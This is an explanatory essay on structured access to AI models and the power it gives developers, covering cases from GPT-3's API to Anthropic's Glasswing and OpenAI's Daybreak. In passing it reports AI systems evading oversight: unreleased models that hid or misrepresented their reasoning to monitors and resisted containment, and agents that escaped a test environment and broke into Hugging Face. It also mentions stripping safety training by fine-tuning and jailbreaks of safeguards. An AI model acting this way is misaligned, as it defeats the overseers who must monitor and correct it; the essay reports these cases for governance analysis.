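# Structured access to AI: the power it gives developers, and whether government policy can offset it

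## What is structured access, and why does it raise a worry about power?

Structured access lets people use an artificial intelligence (AI) model without giving them a copy of it. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and decides who may use it, for what purpose and on what terms. Users send requests over the internet and get the model's output back. OpenAI offers its main GPT models this way, and Anthropic does the same with Claude.

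Toby Shevlane, a researcher in AI governance, introduced the term "structured access" in a handbook chapter, *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022). Some writers call it "structured capability access". Shevlane recommended it as a safety measure that keeps dangerous abilities out of general circulation while people go on using the safe ones. But it also gives the developer power over everyone who comes to depend on the model. Shevlane raised that objection himself and answered that governments and outside bodies could take back much of the power, which was a proposal at the time.

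### Downloading a model and using a service

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that a computer learned during training and uses to turn an input into an output. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but copying their weights is cheap by comparison. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, study it, alter it and pass it on. A model whose developer posts the weights for anyone to download is called an open-weight model.

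Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take the file down, which deters casual users, but by then there may be copies on private disks or other sites. Flaws are also harder to fix in an open-weight model, because its developer can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it, while a company that hosts a model can fix it for all its users at once.

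Users who hold a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users can undo that by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on new examples. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large open-weight model, for under $200 of computing. They conclude from such results that evaluating the released model's safety reveals little about the altered versions people make from it.

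Open release lets people adapt a model to a minority language, keep sensitive data on their own machines, and check a developer's claims for themselves. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse an open release. That warning comes partly from a company that releases open models itself, the Chinese developer Z.AI, which helped write the framework. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest, because the risks spread across countries once the weights are out.

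A middle course is for the developer to publish most of a system and hold back the dangerous part. Microsoft's researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a conversational model, by leaving an essential piece of code out of the public release. Krueger (2022), in *Structured access to AI capabilities*, a summary of Shevlane's chapter, explains that this failed to separate good uses from bad ones, because the model was useless to everyone without the code and users could find a substitute that made it fully available.

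### Two families of controls

Structured access tries to separate the uses by controlling the interaction instead of the information. Shevlane sorts the available measures into two families.

Use controls limit who may use a model, what they may use it for, and which of its abilities they get. A developer might vet customers before giving them access, or set up the system to decline to give medical diagnoses. Vetting depends on knowing who the user is. The restriction on diagnoses works on anonymous users too, but it also blocks doctors who have a good reason to ask.

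Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping those limits by changing the model or making their own copy. Someone can copy a hosted model without breaking in, by asking it enough questions and training an imitation on the answers. A quota on queries makes this slower and easier to notice. Fine-tuning also needs monitoring, because some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model for their business, and Toh and Jain cite a case in which researchers used such a service to remove a closed model's protections. The provider of a hosted model can at least detect such an attack and cut off the account, and it can vet fine-tuning requests beforehand.

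In principle, a developer could apply both kinds of controls to software that runs on the customer's own computer, through licences, encryption or special hardware. Krueger's summary expresses doubt about this, because a determined user who has the program may break these protections. Structured access therefore relies on cloud services, where the weights never leave the developer's machines.

The safety case for structured access is that a developer can change its decisions about access after release. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, a short account of the chapter for general readers, Shevlane connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they become apparent. A developer that hosts its model can see from how people use it that something is going wrong, then restrict or withdraw access. Outside researchers can also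 test the model through the same service and find some of its faults before copies have spread around the world.

Structured access lets a developer respond to misuse, but it doesn't guarantee safe use. Attackers still get past the safeguards of AI models at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The developer also has to spot misuse among what may be hundreds of thousands of users, and it keeps control over access only if the model's weights stay secret. The same report found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

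### GPT-3, the first large example

OpenAI published the weights of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. In June 2020, it instead offered the much larger GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would help pay for its research, few organisations could have run such large models anyway, and with an API the company could respond to misuse, whereas with an open model "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications."

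The controls were partly technical and partly administrative. OpenAI admitted only approved customers, and each product had to pass a review before launch. Reviewers asked how risky the product was, who would use it, and how open-ended it was. They thought a tool that produced unlimited text from any prompt invited more abuse than one with a narrow purpose and a person checking the output. OpenAI cut off uses that it found to cause harm, such as harassment and spam. Its rules also prohibited some uses that are legal in many places, such as targeted political advertising.

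OpenAI withdrew access to the original GPT-3 models from 4 January 2024, in the ordinary course of business. It offered replacements, but two of these were themselves due for shutdown on 28 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* list. By contrast, anyone who kept a copy of GPT-2 can still run it. The same control that lets a developer withdraw a dangerous model also lets it withdraw one that a small firm has built a product on, or that a scientist needs to repeat an experiment.

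### The objection, and Shevlane's reply

As Shevlane puts the objection, developers may make bad decisions about access because they have a commercial interest in the outcome, and they are accountable to no one for their decisions, good or bad.

OpenAI's list of reasons, which puts revenue first, gives the first part some support. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, likewise warn that companies may lack the incentive to manage access responsibly, especially where doing so conflicts with their duties to investors. Commercial interest could lead a developer to approve a risky customer who pays well, or to refuse a competitor or an unfriendly researcher. Kembery and colleagues argue that overly loose access raises the risk of misuse, while overly tight access can hold back safety research and centralise power.

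An early case illustrates the second part. Jason Rohrer, an independent game developer, used GPT-3 to build Project December, a service that let people design their own chatbots. One man made a chatbot that resembled his dead fiancée. Futurism reported that OpenAI told Rohrer in September 2021 to water down the project or shut it down. According to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI required him to stop offering custom chatbots, filter sensitive topics, and add a tool to monitor users if he wanted to keep his access.

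OpenAI may well have been right. A chatbot that imitates the dead could harm a grieving person, and the company had said from the start that it worried about open-ended products. But OpenAI wrote the guidelines, judged that Rohrer's product broke them, and set the terms on which he could continue. The two parts of the objection therefore need different remedies, since better motives inside the company would help with the first but not the second.

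Research access raised the same issue, though less visibly. In 2020, OpenAI had places for very few of the tens of thousands who applied to its academic programme, and it gave priority to work on fairness and representation. That choice was defensible, but it meant OpenAI was deciding which questions about its own model would be studied first.

Shevlane responds by treating structured access as one part of a larger system of governance. Governments can forbid developers from undermining rules on use, much as they bar shops from selling alcohol to minors. They can also set standards for which abilities a developer offers to whom, and require a minimum level of access for researchers. If governments are the wrong bodies to write these standards, civil society organisations could write them instead. Shevlane also suggests that a central body could handle access. He doubts that open release would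 distribute power as effectively as its supporters expect.

The comparison with alcohol explains why a hosted service might suit a regulator. The state puts a duty on shops rather than following every teenager around, because each sale has to go through a seller. Under structured access, each use of an AI model similarly goes through the developer, who can be given a duty. When people run downloaded weights themselves, no seller is involved at the moment of use, so there is nobody to put the duty on.

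The comparison with alcohol sales is weaker on refusals. Alcohol laws require shops to turn some customers away, but offer very little to a customer who is wrongly refused. Similarly, a ban on undermining the rules addresses developers that are too lax but does nothing for someone like Rohrer, who wanted to keep his access. Of the measures Shevlane lists, only the minimum for researchers plainly obliges a developer to let someone in, though standards could be written to do so. There are also far fewer developers of the most capable models than shops, and deciding whether a product is "too open-ended" takes judgement, while a buyer's age is easy to check.

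Krueger summarises the reply by saying that, with effective policy, the centralisation of power "is of less concern." This conclusion depends on the policy being effective, but the 2022 chapter proposes these measures without testing any of them.

### Four questions to ask of any access decision

To test the reply, we need some idea of what it would mean for a developer to be accountable. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, which can include fines or having its decision blocked or amended. The definition was written for European public bodies, but it also works well for AI developers. In Bovens's view, publishing information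 is not enough for accountability, because nobody in particular has to examine it.

Work on AI sets similar conditions. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, say accountability requires a recognised authority, the possibility of interrogation and a limit on power. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, want every AI laboratory to state publicly which outsiders check its decisions and what they can do when they disagree. They find that for most laboratories, outsiders can ask questions, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

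For access to AI models, these ideas come down to four questions: who makes the access decision, by what criteria, who can see it, and who can overturn it. Toh and Jain compare three answers to the first: developers decide quickly but without independent verification; regulators have authority but are slow and work with coarse categories; and an independent body, the option they favour, could certify decisions against published tests. The last question matters most, because if nobody can overturn a decision, answering the other three only documents it. It also applies to open release, where the developer makes one decision for everybody and no court or regulator can reverse it afterwards.

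GPT-3 in 2020 provides a baseline. OpenAI decided which applications to permit. It published an outline of its criteria, with review questions and a list of forbidden harms, and said it would keep refining the categories of use it supported. Applicants learned their own results, but in its announcement OpenAI did not promise a public record of approvals and refusals or name anyone outside the company who could reverse a decision. Shevlane observed that OpenAI made these decisions itself and suggested handing them to a trusted, neutral third party.

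## What power does control of access give a developer?

A company that hosts its own model can admit or refuse users, set the rules they work under, watch what they do, cut them off, and keep a better model for itself. OpenAI could do all of this with GPT-3 in 2020, but losing access, or never getting it, mattered far less then. By 2026 the strongest models could find serious flaws in software that hundreds of millions of people rely on, and Anthropic's researchers were using them to automate much of their own work.

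### Admitting and refusing users

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company held it back from general release. It offered the model only to organisations it chose, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners: the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network-equipment maker Cisco, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase, and the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic subsidised the work by committing up to $100 million in usage credits.

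On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, which brought the total to around 200. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that the company wanted industries missing from the first group, such as power, water and healthcare, and suppliers whose code many other organisations use. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. The company wrote that a successful attack on each one's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not name them, but the Financial Times reported that they included Samsung and NATO, according to 9to5Mac (2026).

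Those reasons are sensible, but an outsider could not have used them to predict which organisations Anthropic would choose. In the announcement, Anthropic set no threshold that would entitle an organisation to join and described no way to contest being left out. It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools of this kind, so nearly all of them were still waiting. Anthropic has since moved towards applications, and by November 2026 security teams and life scientists could apply for the latest version through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. By then the White House was also involved in choosing partners.

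OpenAI took applications from an earlier stage. It began a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, and by April individuals could verify their identity and companies could request access for a team, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers. Daybreak Blue makes some of OpenAI's general models less likely to refuse defensive security work. Daybreak Red adds models specialised in cybersecurity, for jobs such as penetration testing, in which a security team, with the owner's permission, attacks a system to find its weak points.

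The tiers also let OpenAI release a model to everyone while holding back some of its abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that only trusted testers would get the strongest of those abilities at first. Under the rules in force in November, anyone with an eligible account could use Astra, but only Red customers could use it with fewer refusals.

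OpenAI publishes the factors it weighs: proof of identity and trustworthiness, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. An individual applying for Blue must be an adult with a paid plan and a physical security key. Only organisations can apply for Red, and they need a further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, the most advanced specialised model. Neither meeting the requirements nor having a commercial contract guarantees a place. OpenAI has explained this process more fully than it explained its GPT-3 reviews, though the factor about strengthening the ecosystem is vague enough that it could favour a large security firm over a small one. OpenAI's overview of the programme does not include the number of approved users, a list of countries, or any mention of an outside body that a refused applicant could turn to.

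Both companies also extend the benefits through intermediaries. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names 16 partners, including Accenture, IBM, KPMG and Cloudflare, which may use the models on their customers' behalf but may not hand the models over. Other firms can apply through a form, and OpenAI contacts those whose work it considers a good fit. Three of the 16 partners, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were also launch partners in Glasswing. Smaller security companies therefore compete with firms that have early access to the strongest models from two developers. Some projects with few resources also benefit. By June, more than 30 open-source projects, including Python and the data-transfer tool cURL, had joined an OpenAI scheme for fixing flaws, ITPro reported.

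### Setting the rules of use

Some access rules protect third parties. Daybreak customers may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access. Other rules protect the developer. Anthropic's terms of service prohibit customers from using Claude to develop competing models, according to the company's system card for Claude Fable 5, a June 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks (quoted in Willison, 2026).

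According to the system card, Anthropic would enforce the ban by making Fable 5 less helpful with requests aimed at frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train a large model or designing chips for it. When the safeguards caught a request about cybersecurity or biology, users would learn that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, had answered instead. But the limits on AI development "will not be visible to the user." A researcher could therefore have received a deliberately worse answer and blamed the research method or the model's ability.

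Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, called the plan "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, found it "shockingly hostile", according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Critics particularly worried about the effect on academic research. Anthropic soon told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and said it would make the limits visible, but it did not remove them.

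A contract that forbids building a competitor mostly restrains customers who intend to honour it. A company that hosts its model can apply the rule to each request, including requests from people who would ignore the contract. Anthropic said one reason for the safeguard was to avoid speeding up those most willing to break its terms, but the safeguard also protects its business. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* lists several possible motives, among them profit, national security, and building a lead large enough to allow a later pause for safety work. Outsiders cannot tell which of these drove the decision, and Transformer argues that who gets to decide matters more. Anthropic's rules of use have also led to a dispute with the US defence department.

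### Observing customers

Structured access depends on some monitoring, because a developer cannot respond to misuse it doesn't detect. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, it began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, even when customers reached them through another company's cloud service. Anthropic said it needed the records to detect attacks spread over many requests and to correct safeguards that blocked harmless ones. It promised to use the data only for safety and not to train models on it, to log all staff access to it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

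Records of customers' requests can be sensitive. A security team's requests may describe unfixed holes in its systems, and a company's requests may reveal an unannounced product. Customers have to rely largely on the developer's promise not to misuse these records, and those that compete with the developer have more reason to worry.

Anthropic has since offered a partial workaround called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which automated monitoring runs on records that stay in the customer's own systems. This lets a developer look for misuse without building its own archive of what customers ask. Until the arrangement was ready, some security customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would retain nothing could keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2.

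### Withdrawing access

In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of the access to its Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models that it had been selling to Windsurf, a start-up that makes software for writing code. News had recently leaked that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for a reported $3 billion. Windsurf said it had less than a week's notice and had always been willing to pay for the capacity. It also warned that such conduct would harm others in the industry. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that the reported takeover was the main reason. He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting partnerships. Both accounts appear in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025).

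Anthropic may have been entitled to choose its customers, but it restricted Windsurf's access because of a report that OpenAI was buying the company. Techzine pointed out in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) that nobody had confirmed the purchase and that, as far as the public knew, Windsurf was still independent. Windsurf also competed with Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The damage was limited because Windsurf's users could still connect their own Anthropic accounts, and the company offered them Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a discount. The harm would have been greater for a product built on a model with no close substitute.

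Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself, alleging a breach of contract. WIRED reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with OpenAI's own models on coding, creative writing and safety-sensitive requests. Anthropic's spokesperson said that OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Claude's coding tools shortly before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI said it respected the decision but called it disappointing. According to TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy*, OpenAI maintained that it had been measuring its progress, and that testing competitors' systems was standard industry practice and helped improve safety.

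OpenAI had its own models and could manage without Claude. Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. TechRepublic took this to include OpenAI, while The Decoder reported that Anthropic had not made clear whether OpenAI would still qualify. Either way, a competitor needed Anthropic's permission to check Claude's safety.

### Keeping the best model

A developer can also use a model heavily without offering it to anyone else. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used for coding, generating data and longer tasks that it carried out by itself. The company saw a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks and had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described this as routine, since it trains many exploratory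 versions that it never means to sell.

By November some staff doubted that the strongest models should ever be released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. In internal tests the models had been hard or impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. The number of sources does not show how many employees agree, but neither company dismissed the concern in its reply. OpenAI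 said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company.

Keeping a dangerous model inside the company prevents the public from misusing it, but the model can still do harm while the company uses it. As Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Unreleased models had already caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face.

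Internal use also gives the developer an advantage that customers cannot buy. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. If the best current model is also the best tool for building the next one, as Transformer argues, a company that keeps it may pull further ahead of everyone limited to the public version. Some of Mills's sources would accept that outcome on safety grounds. They suggest keeping frontier models within the leading companies and letting the public benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. The companies would then choose which problems the strongest models work on and who may use the results.

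### What publishing the weights would change

Some of this power comes from hosting the model and some from being able to build it. One way to separate the two is to imagine that Anthropic published the weights of Mythos 5.

| Power | After publication |
|---|---|
| Admit or refuse users | Gone for this model, since anyone could download it. Anthropic could still choose the customers of its own hosted service. |
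| Set rules of use | Much weaker. A licence could forbid some uses, but users could remove the built-in safeguards. |
| Observe customers | Gone for copies on other people's machines. |
| Withdraw access | Gone for every copy already made. |
| Keep the best model | Unchanged for any better model that Anthropic had not published. |

The last power survives because it rests on chips, capital and skilled staff. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which computing power produces better models, which attract customers, whose payments finance the next generation. Publishing one model's weights would help competitors catch up with that model but would not give them the means to train its successor.

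Computing power also limits what people can do with a published model. Anthropic did not have enough to meet the demand it expected for Fable 5. It included the model in subscription plans for only the first two weeks and planned to charge extra after that until it had enough capacity. Anthropic was also short of computing power in Windsurf's case, if Kaplan's account is right. With public weights, Windsurf could have looked for chips elsewhere without Anthropic's consent. But it would probably have rented them from a large cloud company, and Marciniak warns that models which look like alternatives may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sold access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services and were also Glasswing launch partners.

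In Marciniak's view, a company's control poses the greatest risk when four conditions coincide: people need the service to take part in economic or social life, they cannot easily replace the provider, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. Marciniak does not think size alone makes control troubling. Windsurf could replace Claude with some difficulty, but a power company left out of Glasswing in April 2026 had no equivalent available, at least for a while. Anthropic expected many other developers to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. A developer's power to refuse access is strongest while it has such a lead, and the length of the lead depends partly on how soon open-weight models catch up.

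Hosting therefore gives a developer with a technical lead control over other people's work. A rule on access could limit that control without changing the developer's lead.

### The developers' case for their discretion

The best argument for letting developers choose who gets access is that defenders need time. If attackers and defenders get a model like Mythos on the same day, attackers need to find only one flaw that nobody has fixed. Glasswing's first partners used their early access to find more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about two months. By repairing widely used software, a small group of users can also protect millions of people who never had access to the model.

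Finding a flaw protects users only once someone has written a fix and users have installed it. Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and fixing flaws is now the bottleneck. That strengthens the case for giving access to the people who maintain the software, and weakens the case for including many firms that would mainly find more flaws. The need for a head start also doesn't settle which defenders should get access first. Anthropic's preference for organisations whose failure would affect the most people is easy to defend, but a public body could have applied the same criterion.

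Another reason to trust developers is that they learn what a model can do before outsiders do. Anthropic tested whether its Mythos-class models could predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The models outperformed specialised software without being trained for the task. Because the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, Anthropic sent most of Fable 5's biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. Few outsiders could have known in time that this precaution was necessary.

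Developers can still misjudge their own safeguards, and outsiders with access can quickly find weaknesses that a developer's testing programme missed. On 2 June 2026 Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. A week later it released Fable 5, saying its new safeguards were strong enough. An outside bug bounty, which offers rewards for finding faults, had found no universal jailbreak (a general method for defeating the safeguards) in over 1,000 hours of testing. Transformer reported that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute broke through the safeguards within hours and came close to a universal jailbreak within days. Anthropic acknowledged the institute's progress in its launch announcement.

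Speed is also an advantage. Glasswing grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in eight weeks, and a public authority that had to consult, publish criteria and hear objections would probably have taken longer. Anthropic was just as quick to reverse itself on Fable 5's hidden limits, but it did so because people read about them on page 13 of a 319-page document and protested. If the company had left that passage out, nobody outside would have known there was anything to correct.

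Developers can also use their discretion to share a model's benefits widely without giving everyone direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that most of the risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can steer the model. Someone who receives only a finished repair or a security alert has much less opportunity to do that. This approach lets more people benefit, but Anthropic and its partners still decide what the model works on.

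### How experts rank the risk

Experts already considered concentrated power one of the most serious AI risks before Glasswing began. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts conducted in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds, the experts rated how severe the harm from 24 risks would be in the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), with each expert rating only the risks within their expertise.

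Assuming organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts rated the severity of power centralisation at 3.47 on average. It ranked fourth, but the gap was too small to matter: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for first at 3.49. On average, the experts saw an 18.0% chance (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%) that power centralisation would cause catastrophic harm by 2030, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. In a separate question, all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, and 23.5% included power centralisation, second to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

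These percentages summarise beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues caution against reading them as measured frequencies. The category is also much wider than control of access. It covers any AI-driven concentration of power and resources, as well as unequal sharing of benefits, so a company with a huge stock of chips would count even if it published every model it trained.

When the experts assumed that governments and companies would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, their estimate for catastrophic harm from power centralisation fell from 18% to 11%. Their estimate for competitive dynamics, the danger that developers race each other into releasing unsafe systems, fell further, from about 17% to 7%. Saeri and colleagues did not define these efforts, so each expert may have imagined different policies. One participant said power centralisation might be so persistent because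 the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which strengthens their position and makes the process hard to reverse by technical means alone.

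## Would open release spread power more widely?

Publishing a model's weights ends most of the developer's control over who uses the model and how, so many supporters of open models see it as the natural remedy for concentrated power. Some also argue that safety rules that keep models closed would create the inequality they ought to prevent. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made this argument in 2023.

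### Howard's argument

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and an authority to enforce them, possibly through licences. He argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, will never be used to do harm. In his view, a regulator that insists on such a guarantee can get it only by denying people access to the model itself and limiting them to a narrow, supervised service.

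The people inside the company still have the whole model. They can fine-tune it, study its weights, run it without restrictions and use it to build a better one. Howard thinks the rules would be unnecessary but tolerable if AI turns out to be only moderately important. But the rules were meant for a future in which AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, and then nobody limited to the service could compete with anyone who had the model.

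Howard then considers how ambitious people would get access to the full models. A large company or a government could train its own, for roughly $100 million at the time. Others could get the weights through bribery, blackmail or hacking, and copy them for free. Others would seek jobs at the companies that hold the models or the departments that oversee them. A licensing board that decided who could build the technology might become the most powerful group in the world and an obvious target for regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. The full technology would therefore end up with the rich, the well placed and the unscrupulous, while the public would get only the safe version. Howard expects such a large difference in power to end in subjugation or violence.

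Howard would regulate uses of AI instead. People who cause harm with a model would be liable for it, anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and equipment such as DNA printers would get better protection. If the models were open, many more people could look for threats and build defences. He accepts that some would misuse them, but expects the good done by the well-meaning majority to outweigh the harm.

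Anthropic's restricted-access programme of April 2026 produced something like the gap Howard described, since about 50 organisations could use a model that was closed to everyone else. But Anthropic chose to hold the model back without a licensing law requiring it, so defeating the white paper's proposals would not have prevented this inequality. Howard also claimed that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That claim has held up badly. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts. One could call a test a kind of use, but a law that covered only finished applications would not have applied to this incident.

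Whether a well-meaning majority can protect against attackers also depends on timing. Repairs take longer than attacks, so attackers may do better in the first months after a release even if defenders greatly outnumber them.

### A freedom to use, without a power to set rules

Shevlane agrees that open release lets more people use a model, but in *Structured access* he doubts that it spreads power. He explains why with a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. For Hohfeld, you have a freedom to do something if you have no duty to refrain from it, and you have a power if you can change what other people are permitted or obliged to do. A homeowner may be free to paint the front door any colour, while a town council that can make rules about front doors has a power over every homeowner in town.

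Someone who downloads a model can use it as they like, but they get no say over what anyone else does with it, even when it affects them. According to Shevlane, the only way to distribute a hosting developer's power is to put the developer under wider governance.

"Democratising AI" can mean letting many people use the technology, or letting people decide together how developers design and deploy it. The second is closer to democracy in the political sense. The two can conflict. Suppose voters decide that nobody should use a model to impersonate real people. A developer that hosts the model can apply the decision to every request, but once the weights are public, anyone who disagrees can ignore it.

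The downloader does gain what Hohfeld calls an immunity, which Shevlane doesn't discuss. A person has an immunity when someone else lacks the power to change their position. Customers of a hosted service have very little of this. OpenAI could change the terms on which Jason Rohrer ran his chatbot service, and Anthropic could cut most of Windsurf's supply at less than a week's notice. If they had built on downloaded weights, the developers might have complained or sued over a licence, but they could not have switched the model off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) worries a good deal about the misuse of open models, but its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts this among their benefits, because they offer a dependable base that no provider can alter or withdraw.

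The freedom to run a model themselves can let customers escape its developer's power, even if it gives them no power over others. It can also help customers who never use it, because a developer that knows they could leave has a reason to treat them well. It does much less for people who aren't customers. For example, someone who appears in a fake video gains nothing from being free to run the model that made it.

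Shevlane's comparison is also a little too favorable to structured access. He compares open release with a hosted model under public rules, but in 2022 those rules were only a proposal. Without them, users of a hosted model have neither the freedom that open release would give them nor the collective say that public rules would. Open release offers them a modest gain immediately, but they might lose a larger one later, since nobody can recall the weights once good rules exist.

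### Who would gain most?

Shevlane's other reply is that people who have the same model may not all be able to use it in the same ways. Making handcuffs widely available does not spread the power to arrest people, because police officers have the legal authority to use handcuffs and other people don't. Similarly, an employee cannot simply start using AI surveillance software on the boss. Many AI tools may mainly benefit those who already have authority, data or money. Shevlane calls the analogy crude, and concludes only that there is no simple link between wider availability and more equal power.

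The analogy works for surveillance software because surveillance needs a position of authority, but finding flaws in software takes only a capable model, some computing power, and the program's code, which is often public. AISI calculated in July 2026 that one long simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Both a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project and a petty criminal can afford those prices, so open release does spread power in this case. The handcuffs argument is therefore weakest for some of the abilities that developers have the most reason to hold back.

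Running the largest open models still takes money. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in autumn 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that they take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, so a home computer almost certainly cannot run the model. Most people would have to rent machines or pay a company that hosts it. Where the licence allows, they can at least choose among hosts, which they could not do if only the developer had the weights.

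### How long does an exclusive position last?

An open model is a good alternative to a gatekeeper's closed model only if it is nearly as capable and is released soon enough. We can use the 2026 releases to measure how long after a closed model a comparable open one arrives.

| Date in 2026 | Release | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Organisations that Anthropic selected |
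| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public could use Fable 5, with safeguards; selected organisations could use Mythos 5 |
| 16 July | Kimi K3 | Users of Moonshot's service |
| Late July | Kimi K3's weights | Anyone able to run them |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | The public |
| 23 October | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Users of Moonshot's service |
| 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights | Anyone able to run them |

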